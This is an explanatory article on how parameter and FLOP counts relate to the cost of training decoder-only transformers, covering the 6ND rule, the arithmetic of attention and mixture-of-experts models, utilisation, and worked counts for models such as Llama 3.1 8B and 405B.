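# Can parameter and FLOP counts predict the cost of training decoder-only transformers?

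## What is being counted, and what does "training cost" mean?

A decoder-only transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token at each position. Developers train it on a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine those scores, until the token that actually comes next tends to score well. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so anyone planning one wants to estimate the bill in advance. The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate because the network's dimensions fix the number of parameters, and the numbers of parameters and training tokens together nearly determine the arithmetic. Converting that amount into a bill depends on the chips, the software and their prices as well as on the model.

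### The parts of the network

Text enters the model through the embedding, a table with one row of numbers (a vector) for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up the row for each incoming token takes almost no arithmetic, but the table can be large. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with a vocabulary of 131,084 tokens and vectors 2,880 numbers long, so its embedding alone holds about 378 million parameters.

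The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (24 in EngGPT2). Each layer has an attention block, through which a token uses information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The attention block has four weight matrices. Three of them turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth turns the block's result back into an ordinary vector. Between these two steps, the attention core multiplies each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and uses the products to take a weighted average of their values. The computation this takes per token grows with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model handles in one sequence. But the attention core has no parameters, so an estimate of training cost based only on parameters leaves it out.

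The feed-forward block consists of two or three large matrices that widen each vector and then narrow it again. In a typical three-matrix design, it holds about three quarters of a layer's weights, by the arithmetic in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. EngGPT2 has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so it processes each token with only about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters.

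The last component is the output head, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. It can share its weights with the embedding, but unlike the embedding it requires a full matrix multiplication for every token. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 28-layer model of about 2 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards. The output head needed as much computation as several layers, so when they split the model into two stages on different cards, they gave 18 layers to the stage with the embedding and only 10 to the stage with the head.

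### What happens in a training step

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* lists three steps that training repeats. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text, and the software measures how far its predictions were from the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, the software works back from that error through the layers and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how a small change in the parameter would raise or lower the error. The optimizer update then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

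The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to carry the error to the layer below. Most counts ignore the optimizer update because it happens once per batch instead of once per token, and a batch in current practice holds roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. Leaving it out has little effect on the operation count but may matter more for estimates of training time, since Hugging Face warns that optimizer steps take a lot of compute time.

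### FLOP, and FLOP per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either meaning, so readers must tell from context whether a figure is an amount or a rate.

Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention, a multiply-add counts as two FLOP, but some profilers (programs that measure what software executes) count it as one because the hardware performs both operations in a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counts two because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds. Mixing the two conventions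 introduces an error of a factor of two.

Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Five different costs

**Operations** are the total FLOP of the run, which in principle depend only on the model and the data. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, scores entries on FLOP per token because a slow chip or inefficient code doesn't change the number. The count still depends on which operations are included. The benchmark counts matrix, convolution and attention operations, but excludes optimizer updates, normalization and other elementwise steps.

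**GPU-hours** measure how long a training run occupies its accelerators, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). One accelerator held for one hour counts as one GPU-hour, whether it is computing or idle.

**Elapsed time** is the calendar time a project takes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open 32-billion-parameter model, presents it as more representative of the resources the project needed than a single dollar amount. The project took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That includes time for evaluating and merging checkpoints, and at least a day lost to instability. Adding chips shortens elapsed time, but usually less than proportionally. When Luo and colleagues went from 24 GPUs to 96, the speed of each GPU fell from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP/s, so four times the hardware gave about 3.2 times the total speed.

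Measuring training cost in **money** requires an hourly price for each chip, and prices differ more than the chips do. Luo and colleagues report $1.79 an hour for an A100 and $4.00 for an H200 on a public rental platform in August 2026. For their own consumer cards they use $0.31 an hour, calculated by spreading the purchase price and electricity over five years. At that rate, their main run of 22,514 GPU-hours cost about $6,900. They state that this covers one repetition of the finished recipe and excludes data preparation, failed experiments and salaries.

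**Energy** can also be estimated from GPU-hours, given an assumption about power. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) starts from 2,020 H100-hours at 600 watts, adds 30% for the host machines and 8% for the data centre's own consumption, and gets 1.7 megawatt-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, multiplies roughly 2 million logged GPU-hours by 560 watts per module and adds nothing further, which gives 1.1 gigawatt-hours. The small study's figure per GPU-hour is about 50% higher, mostly because it adds the host machines and the data centre's consumption. The choice of which hours to include matters even more, since the whole Apertus 1.5 project had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, more than four times the total for the logged training stages.

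### From operations to money

Two formulas connect the operation count to the bill:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

money = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the chip maker's stated maximum, utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. EngGPT2's pretraining (its main training stage) is a rare case where the developers published every term.

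| Quantity | Calculated, measured or assumed | EngGPT2 pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Calculated from the model's dimensions and the number of tokens | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Peak FLOP/s | Read from the maker's data sheet | 312 trillion (A100) |
| Utilisation | Measured during a run, assumed before it | 21% |
| GPU-hours | Calculated before a run, measured after it | about 235,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | Assumed, or taken from a contract | €2 |
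| Money | Calculated | about €470,000 |

At full peak speed, the same arithmetic would have taken about 49,000 GPU-hours. The whole difference is due to utilisation. Chips wait for data from their own memory and from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. The operation count includes none of these delays, so the utilisation percentage has to account for them all. Utilisation also varies within a project. EngGPT2's fell to about 8% in a later stage of training, and that stage accounted for 2% of all the operations and 5% of the GPU-hours.

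A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H200 has a stated peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s in the common 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit one, so a run that mixes the two has no single obvious peak.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues used the first formula in reverse, working out the operations from their known GPU-hours and utilisation. This does not check the operation count independently, because utilisation is itself a ratio of counted operations to peak speed. The common rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token (6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens) gives a rough forward estimate. With 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, the estimate is 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth below the 5.7 × 10²² that the developers report for all stages together. Rounding in the "3 billion" explains some of the gap, and the attention core probably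 explains some more.

### Where the counts came from, and who uses them

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) related a model's error to the computation used to train it. To estimate that computation, the paper tabulated the parameters and FLOP per token of each part of the network, then reduced the table to roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied the same reasoning to seventeen models in an appendix. It counted two FLOP per active parameter per token for the forward pass and multiplied by three to include the backward pass. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The appendix omitted the attention operation because it typically used less than 10% of the total in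 those models.

Scaling researchers still use this method and have extended it to newer kinds of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses six FLOP per parameter per token for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own sampled answers, it adds two for generating each token and two for scoring it with a reference model, for a total of ten.

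Engineers use parameter and FLOP counts to plan training runs and diagnose slow ones. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, advised in *Transformer Math 101* (2023) that throughput below 115 trillion FLOP/s per A100 probably means there is a problem in the model or the hardware configuration. This check works only if the operation count is accurate enough to reveal a slow run. For planning, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) converts planned FLOP into GPU-hours, using the 38–43% utilisation that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 as a guide.

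Outsiders rely on the counts when developers publish little. Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate a model's training FLOP. One is to count the operations from the architecture, and the other is to multiply GPU time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, which it suggests setting at 30% for large language models. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the first method to compare its own models with other developers'. For one of these, Trinity Large, it uses the 13 billion active parameters and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would have given a figure about thirty times larger.

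The European Commission (2025) gives the same two formulas in its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Developers' duties under the Act depend partly on training FLOP, and the Commission accepts any method of estimating it that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

### Three kinds of trust

These users need different things from a count, and a count can be good enough for one of them and useless to another.

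Numerical accuracy, the narrowest demand, means that the formula returns the number one would get by adding up every weight or every operation under the same definition. Formulas have a very good record on this. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares a short formula with exact parameter counts for sixteen models, from about 5 million to 900 million parameters, and the two always differ by less than 0.1%. The same table also gives the count by Kaplan and colleagues' definition, which leaves out the vocabulary matrices and is 8% lower for the largest model and 94% lower for the smallest. Both counts are correct under their own definitions, but a reader who sees only "N" cannot tell which definition was used.

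People who choose between designs need the count to rank them correctly by training cost. *Auto-Research Arena* makes FLOP the goal in its own right, but most designers care about FLOP because they expect fewer operations to mean fewer GPU-hours. That expectation holds when the candidates reach similar utilisation. A design with 20% fewer operations still takes longer on the same chips if its utilisation is more than 20% lower. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, trained two models of nominally 100 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each, with the same type of GPU. The 6ND rule gives both the same FLOP count, but the conventional model took 1.7 GPU-hours and the other, which replaces some of the ordinary attention with a newer mechanism, took 2.6. At a billion parameters the gap was proportionally much smaller, 233 GPU-hours against 272, so a penalty measured on small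 models can be a poor guide to the penalty on larger ones.

Predicting cost is the most demanding task, because the planner needs to know the utilisation itself and can't just assume it is similar across designs. A planner who knew EngGPT2's pretraining FLOP exactly and assumed Epoch AI's suggested utilisation of 30% would have budgeted about 163,000 GPU-hours, or €326,000 at the developers' price. Assuming the 40% typical of Llama 3.1 would have given about 122,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what the run used.

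## How are a transformer's parameters counted?

Almost every parameter in a transformer sits in a matrix, and a matrix that turns a vector of m numbers into a vector of n numbers has m × n weights. A model's parameter count is therefore approximately the sum of these products over all its matrices. The matrix sizes follow from the configuration, a short file that developers publish with an open model's weights. In the formulas below, d is the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token), L is the number of layers, f is the width inside the feed-forward block, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

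### One layer, matrix by matrix

An attention block runs several heads side by side, each with its own short queries, keys and values. Let q be the combined length of a token's queries across all heads, and k the combined length of its keys, which is also the combined length of its values. The query matrix has d × q weights, and the key and value matrices have d × k each. The output matrix has q × d. Adding the four gives

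attention = 2d(q + k)

In the original design, every query head has its own key and value, so k equals q. The heads usually divide the width evenly, which makes q equal to d. The block then has 4d² weights.

An older feed-forward block has one matrix that widens the vector from d to f and one that narrows it again, so it has 2df weights. Llama, DeepSeek and many other models use a gated block instead. Two matrices widen the vector, the block multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and a third matrix narrows the result, giving 3df weights. Designers often reduce f to offset the third matrix. A gated block with f = 8d/3 has 8d² weights, the same as an ungated one with f = 4d.

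The remaining parameters in a layer are vectors. A norm rescales each token's vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. It has d parameters if it only multiplies, and 2d if it also adds a shift. A bias is a list of constants that some models add after a matrix multiplication. In a GPT-2-style layer, with two norms and a bias on every matrix, the norms and biases add about 13d parameters to the 12d² in the matrices. That is 0.14% of the matrix weights at a width of 768, and 0.03% at 4,096.

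Published formulas sometimes miscount these terms, but the error is harmless. *TwIST* (2025), a paper on training sparse subnetworks, includes every bias in a GPT-2-style layer but counts only one of the layer's two norms, for 2d parameters. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026), a mathematical description of the transformer, counts both, for 4d. At a width of 768, the difference is 0.02% of the layer's parameters.

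Outside the layers, the embedding has V × d weights and the output head has another V × d. If the two share their weights ("tied" embeddings), those weights count once. For a model with gated feed-forward blocks and separate vocabulary matrices, the whole count is

N = L × (2d(q + k) + 3df + norms and biases) + final norm + 2Vd

*Prox* (2026), a study of skipping parts of the feed-forward block, uses the same expression for a layer but adds two parameters for each entry of a single head, to account for the normalisation of queries and keys in some recent models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which mixes attention with other kinds of layer, adds 2d for this normalisation, presumably because its norm covers all the heads together. Either count can be right for its own model, and only the model's configuration or code shows which one applies.

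### Twelve times layers times width squared

The best-known shortcut comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They wrote the count as 2dL(2q + f), then set q = d and f = 4d, which was standard at the time. That gives 4d² for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward block:

N ≈ 12Ld²

The shortcut is accurate only if every head has its own keys and values and the feed-forward block has 8d² parameters. It leaves out norms, biases, the vocabulary matrices and the table of position vectors that their models used.

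Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replace the 12 with a coefficient that fits more designs:

2 + 2/g + n × f/d

Here g is the number of query heads that share each key-value head, and n is the number of feed-forward matrices. Their models have g = 1, n = 3 and a nominal f of 8d/3, so the coefficient is again 12. The shortcut is still 2% low for their smallest model and 0.2% low for their largest, because the feed-forward widths in their list are 8d/3 rounded up to a multiple of 128, and the rounding matters more when d is small.

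Other designs have coefficients further from 12. *How To Scale Your Model* works through an example with gated blocks and f = 4d, which give a coefficient of 16. The example model has 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. The textbook's answer is 16 billion parameters, while the unrounded dimensions give 17.4 billion. Most of the gap comes from rounding 4,096 to 4,000, because the formula squares the width.

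### Grouped-query attention

The coefficient includes the term 2/g because most large models no longer give every query head its own keys and values. When a model generates text, the chip has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one, which slows it down. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. This is equivalent to the earlier multi-query attention when there is only one group, and to ordinary multi-head attention when there are as many groups as query heads.

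In T5 XXL, an encoder-decoder model, grouped-query attention with eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, while the average score on seven tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group took 0.24 seconds but scored 46.6.

Developers adopted grouped-query attention to speed up inference, and the smaller parameter count is a side effect. When g query heads share each key and value head, the key and value matrices shrink by a factor of g while the query and output matrices stay the same size, so attention has 2d²(1 + 1/g) weights instead of 4d². With four query heads per group, that is 2.5d². The saving is always less than half of the attention weights.

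Ainslie and colleagues write GQA-8 for eight groups, while g in the formula is the number of query heads in each group. For a model with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, g is therefore 4, which gives 2.5d². Entering 8 by mistake would give 2.25d².

The saving in weights also doesn't reduce the arithmetic in the attention core. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) finds the same number of query-key products with and without sharing, because every query head still compares its query with a key at every earlier position.

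### Llama 3.1 8B in full

Meta released the open model Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024. Its model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives its size only as "8B" and notes that it uses grouped-query attention. The configuration in a copy of the model on Hugging Face lists 32 layers, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, a vocabulary of 128,256, and an output head separate from the embedding. Each attention head has length 4,096 / 32 = 128, so q is 4,096 and k is 8 × 128 = 1,024.

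| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Key and value matrices | 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 268,435,456 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Norms | (32 × 2 + 1) × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Output head | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| **Total** | | **8,030,261,248** |

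The feed-forward blocks hold 70% of the parameters and attention holds 17%. The two vocabulary matrices together have 1.05 billion, or 13%. Without grouped-query attention, the model would have 805 million more parameters.

File sizes provide an independent check on the parameter count. mlx-community's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* converts the chat version of the model to a format with two bytes per weight. Its list of tensors contains the matrices and norms above and no biases, and its four weight files total 16,060,556,314 bytes. At two bytes each, 8,030,261,248 parameters would take 16,060,522,496 bytes. The remaining 33,818 bytes, about 0.0002% of the total, are consistent with the headers that describe the files' contents.

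The 12Ld² shortcut gives 6.44 billion parameters. The layers hold 6.98 billion, so the shortcut is 8% low for the layers and 20% low for the whole model. The error for the layers would be larger if two changes from the old design didn't partly cancel. Grouped-query attention lowers the attention block from 4d² to 2.5d² parameters, while the gated feed-forward block, with f = 3.5d, raises the feed-forward count from 8d² to 10.5d², for a total of 13d² per layer instead of 12d².

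Correcting only some of the assumptions can make the estimate less accurate. With Llama's actual feed-forward width, the longer formula by Kaplan and colleagues, 2dL(2q + f), gives 5.91 billion parameters. This is 15% too low because the formula counts two feed-forward matrices per layer, while Llama has three.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model needs two counts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, separate the parameters that every token uses from those in the experts. If a layer stores E experts and each token uses A of them, then

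total = always-used + E × expert

active = always-used + A × expert

"Expert" means one expert's weights summed over all layers, usually L × 3df, where f is the expert's own width. The always-used part includes attention, norms, the vocabulary matrices, the router and, in some models, a shared expert that processes every token. The router is a small d × E matrix in each layer that scores the experts for each token.

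Suppose Llama 3.1 8B had eight copies of each feed-forward block and used two of them per token. The parameters outside these blocks would total 2.39 billion, and each expert (one copy of every feed-forward block) would add 5.64 billion, so the model would have 47.5 billion total and 13.7 billion active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B (2023), which also uses two of eight experts, has similar counts of 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. Its total is below the 8 × 7 = 56 billion its name suggests because only the feed-forward blocks exist in eight copies, and the experts share everything else.

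The same two equations can be solved for the size of each expert. Subtracting Mixtral's active parameter count from its total leaves 34 billion parameters in the six experts a token doesn't use, or about 5.7 billion per expert. Subtracting the two experts it does use from the active count leaves about 1.7 billion parameters that every token uses. Together, one expert and these shared parameters come to a little over 7 billion, which explains the "7B" in the model's name.

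The share of parameters used for each token differs from the share of experts used. The open model gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, or 3.1%, but 5.13 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters, or 4.4%, because every token also uses attention and the other always-active parts. In the survey by Tao and colleagues, the share of parameters used falls from 28% for Mixtral to under 4% for Kimi K3 (2026), which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. The parameters a token doesn't use still take up memory and add communication.

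Tao and colleagues warn that developers have no standard convention for whether to count embeddings, output heads, image encoders, shared experts and extra heads that predict several tokens ahead. Including or excluding a part changes the active count by a larger percentage than the total because the active count is smaller. In the eight-expert version of Llama imagined above, the embedding's 525 million parameters would be about 1% of the total but nearly 4% of the active count. Either including or excluding the embedding is defensible, since each token uses it but reads only one row.

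### How published formulas differ

An appendix to *Distillation Scaling Laws* sets four parameter counts side by side. Besides their own formula, Busbridge and colleagues list those of Kaplan and colleagues, of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained the Chinchilla model and whose published table of model sizes is itself ambiguous, and of Narayanan and colleagues (2021), who worked on training across large GPU clusters. In the symbols used here, with T for the context length:

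| Term | Kaplan; Hoffmann | Narayanan | Busbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (V + T)d | (V + T)d | Vd |
| Attention matrices, per layer | 4dq | 4dq | 2d(q + k) |
| Feed-forward matrices, per layer | 2df | 2df | 2df or 3df |
| Norms and biases, per layer | none | 3q + f + 6d | 2d + 2 × head length |
| Final norm | none | none | d |
| Output head | none | none | none |

The formulas differ in the attention and feed-forward rows because they describe different architectures. The three older formulas are correct for models with separate keys and values for each head and ungated feed-forward blocks. The row for norms and biases differs partly because of design and partly because Kaplan and colleagues chose to omit these terms, which they say are too small to matter.

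The vocabulary rows can cause larger errors, because they depend on facts that a reader may not think to check. The term Td covers a learned vector for each position in the context. Newer models, including Llama, encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which takes no parameters. None of the four formulas includes a separate term for the output head, which is correct only if the head shares its weights with the embedding.

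For Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the older embedding term would add 537 million position parameters that don't exist and omit the 525 million in the output head. These errors nearly cancel, so its total of 1.06 billion is, by coincidence, within about 1% of the true figure for the two vocabulary matrices. The term in the last column gives 525 million, half of the true figure.

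The label "non-embedding parameters" has more than one meaning. Kaplan and colleagues exclude both vocabulary matrices, and by their definition Llama 3.1 8B has 6.98 billion. *Olmo Hybrid* excludes only one and keeps the output head, which gives 7.50 billion. The full count is 8.03 billion. All three counts follow exactly from the same configuration file and differ only in how they define the model's size.

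## Where does the "six times parameters times tokens" rule come from, and what does it leave out?

The six in the 6ND rule comes from the arithmetic of a single weight matrix. The rule therefore miscounts parameters that aren't used in matrix multiplications, and it leaves out matrix multiplications that involve no parameters.

### Six FLOP per weight

Suppose a matrix turns a vector of m numbers into a vector of n numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of all m inputs, which takes m multiply-adds, so the n outputs together take m × n. That is one multiply-add for every weight in the matrix, or two FLOP per weight per token.

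The backward pass starts from the gradients of the n outputs and calculates a gradient for every weight and every input. A weight's gradient is the input it acted on times the gradient of the output it fed into, summed over the batch. This takes another multiply-add per weight for each token. The layer below needs the input gradients for its own backward pass. Each input affected all n outputs, so its gradient is a weighted sum of n numbers, and the m sums again take m × n multiply-adds. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per weight per token, and the whole training step takes six.

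*How To Scale Your Model* gives the argument in matrix form. Let A hold the input vectors for a batch of tokens, B the weights, and C = AB the outputs. With ᵀ for a matrix whose rows and columns have changed places,

gradient of B = Aᵀ × (gradient of C)

gradient of A = (gradient of C) × Bᵀ

Both lines are matrix products with the same three dimensions as AB in a different order, so each takes exactly as many FLOP as the forward product. For example, the query matrix in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, weights. Its forward pass takes 34 million FLOP per token, and its backward pass takes 67 million.

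Adding up all the matrices gives 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The derivation also shows when six is the wrong number. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count only four FLOP per token for a frozen parameter, one that developers hold fixed while training others. The software still has to carry the error back through a frozen matrix, but it doesn't have to compute the gradient of the weights.

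*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applies the rule to Qwen3 models because they are dense, meaning that they use every parameter outside the embedding on every token. But a dense model can also do a lot of arithmetic that doesn't involve parameters, which the rule leaves out.

### Why the output head counts and the embedding doesn't

The embedding and the output head each have V × d parameters, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the model's width, but the embedding is a table lookup, which takes far less compute than the head's matrix product. For each token in the forward pass, Kaplan and colleagues count 4d FLOP for the embedding and 2dV for the head. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256, the head takes about 64,000 times as many FLOP as the embedding.

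The N in 6ND should therefore include the head and exclude the embedding. If the two share a weight matrix, it should be counted once, as the head. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so using its full 8.03 billion parameters instead of 7.50 billion overstates the matrix arithmetic by 7%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same mistake adds only 0.5%. Leaving out the head, as Kaplan and colleagues did, can cause a far larger error in small models.

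Some published counts also include FLOP for the embedding. Looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying the whole table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) counts FLOP as if the software did that multiplication. The text of *How To Scale Your Model* gives six training FLOP per weight for the head, but its summary table gives twelve for the vocabulary, which would be right only if the embedding were also a full matrix product.

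### The attention core

The attention core has no parameters, so its compute needs a separate formula. Comparing one token's query with one earlier key takes q multiply-adds, where q is again the combined length of a token's queries. Adding the matching value to the weighted average takes another q. Each pair of positions therefore takes 2q multiply-adds, or 4q FLOP, in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many because, as with a weight matrix, both inputs to each product need a gradient. The total for training is 12q FLOP per pair.

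If the count pairs every token with all T positions in the context, and q equals d, a model with L layers needs

12 × L × d × T FLOP per token

In a decoder-only model, however, a causal mask prevents each token from using later ones. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, and the last can attend to all T positions. The sequence has T(T + 1)/2 pairs instead of T², so the average cost per token is almost exactly half:

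6 × L × d × T FLOP per token

*Reviser* (2026), a paper on models that edit text, gives operation counts for the forward pass of a classic layer with a feed-forward width of 4d. A sequence of n tokens takes 12nd² + 2n²d operations per layer if all token pairs are counted, and 12nd² + n²d + nd if only causal pairs are. These are half the FLOP counts used here because *Reviser* treats a multiply-add as one operation, but the ratio between attention and everything else is the same.

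Published estimates of attention compute in the forward pass differ by a factor of two. Kaplan and colleagues and Busbridge and colleagues count 2LdT, while Hoffmann and colleagues and DeepSeek count 4LdT. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, the higher figure probably results from not accounting for the causal mask.

The amount of work the chip does falls between the two counts. FlashAttention, a family of fast attention programs, divides the table of query-key pairs into blocks and skips any block that the mask covers completely. Blocks along the diagonal are only partly masked, so the chip still computes some pairs that the mask discards. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that causal attention runs about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as attention without the mask, rather than twice as fast.

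These programs also recalculate the query-key products in the backward pass because they don't store them during the forward pass. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) therefore counts five matrix products in the backward pass for every two in the forward pass, a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.

The causal count is the better choice for model FLOP, the operations that the mathematics of training requires, because the result never depends on the masked half of the table. The all-pairs count suits software that calculates the full table and then discards half.

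### How the attention term compares with the rest

A classic layer has 12d² weights, so L of them take 72Ld² FLOP per token in training. Dividing the causal attention term by this gives

attention core / weight matrices = 6LdT / 72Ld² = T / (12d)

The number of layers cancels, so the ratio depends only on the context length T relative to the width d. If the count includes every pair of tokens, the ratio is T/(6d). *How To Scale Your Model* also counts every pair but gives T/(8d) because it assumes gated feed-forward blocks, with 16d² weights per layer. It concludes that attention becomes dominant only beyond a context of 8d tokens, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Excluding the pairs removed by the causal mask raises that threshold to 16d.

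Kaplan and colleagues used the ratio to justify leaving out the attention core, writing that context-dependent compute is a relatively small fraction of the total when d is greater than T/12. That threshold is too low, because at d = T/12 the attention core uses as much compute as all the weight matrices, and 6ND counts only half of the total. The omission is safe when d is *much* greater than T/12, which they said was true of the models they mainly studied.

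The experiments in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" usually used a context of 1,024 tokens, so T/12 was about 85. Dividing that by the model's width gives the fraction that attention adds to the layers' compute. Attention adds 5% at a width of 1,600, which is the width of the largest GPT-2, and 67% at a width of 128, which is the width of a two-layer model in the experiments. The addition stays below 10% if the context is less than about 1.2 times the width.

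Larger models are usually wider, so the rule gets better with scale if the context stays the same. Busbridge and colleagues make this precise for models with a fixed ratio of width to depth. With N as the parameters in the layers alone, their forward cost per token is

2N × (1 + a × T / N^(1/3) + b × V / N^(2/3))

The constants a and b depend only on the model's shape. The term with T is attention, and the term with V is the output head. Giving the layers a thousand times as many parameters divides attention's relative compute by ten and the head's by a hundred. For classic layers and a width 128 times the depth, attention over a context of 8,192 tokens adds about 31% to the compute at a billion parameters and 3% at a trillion. Busbridge and colleagues kept both terms because they were studying small models that might have long contexts.

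### Checks on small models

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* calculates the attention term for sixteen models, all with a context of 2,048 and a separate output head. With the head included in N, causal attention adds between 10% and 21% to the total. The addition is largest at a width of 384, in the middle of the range. In the narrowest model, which is 96 wide, attention takes 1.8 times as much compute as the layers' weight matrices, but it adds only 11% to the total because 94% of the counted weights are in the head.

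The rule can greatly underestimate the compute needed to train a narrow model with many layers. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of training deep transformers, includes a model with 63 layers and a width of 256. It has 49.8 million parameters outside the vocabulary matrices and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The paper's detailed count is 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.8 times the rule's estimate.

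The number of training steps and the batch size imply a context of about 2,048 tokens. At that length, all-pairs attention adds 133% to the layers' matrix arithmetic, and the output head adds roughly another 26%. Together they account for most of the difference. Counting only causal pairs would add just 67% for attention and leave a large part of the reported figure unexplained, so that figure probably includes every pair.

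Hoffmann and colleagues added up the operations in each part of six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and divided each model's total by 6ND. They found ratios from 0.99 to 1.10 and concluded that the differences were too small to affect their analysis.

Those ratios seem to omit the embedding and output-head operations, although the same appendix includes them in its formula. I calculated the operations in the layers alone from the dimensions listed beside the ratios, assuming a context of 2,048, and the results match five of the six ratios to within 0.01. (The sixth model's size is rounded too coarsely to tell.) With a vocabulary of 32,000, adding the embedding and output-head operations would raise the smallest model's ratio from 1.03 to about 1.6, and adding only the head would raise it to about 1.3. The largest model's ratio would still be only about 1.03. The table is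 therefore good evidence for the rule at several billion parameters but not at 73 million.

### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for a very large model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a feed-forward width of 53,248. Its 128 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so the combined length of a token's keys is 1,024. It uses the same vocabulary as the 8B model, and its training FLOP per token are as follows.

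| Part | Calculation | Trillion FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 6 × 126 × 2 × 16,384 × (16,384 + 1,024) | 0.431 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 6 × 126 × 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 1.979 |
| Output head | 6 × 128,256 × 16,384 | 0.013 |
| **All weight matrices** | | **2.422** |
| Causal attention core, 8,192 tokens | 6 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 | 0.101 |
| Causal attention core, 131,072 tokens | 6 × 126 × 16,384 × 131,072 | 1.624 |

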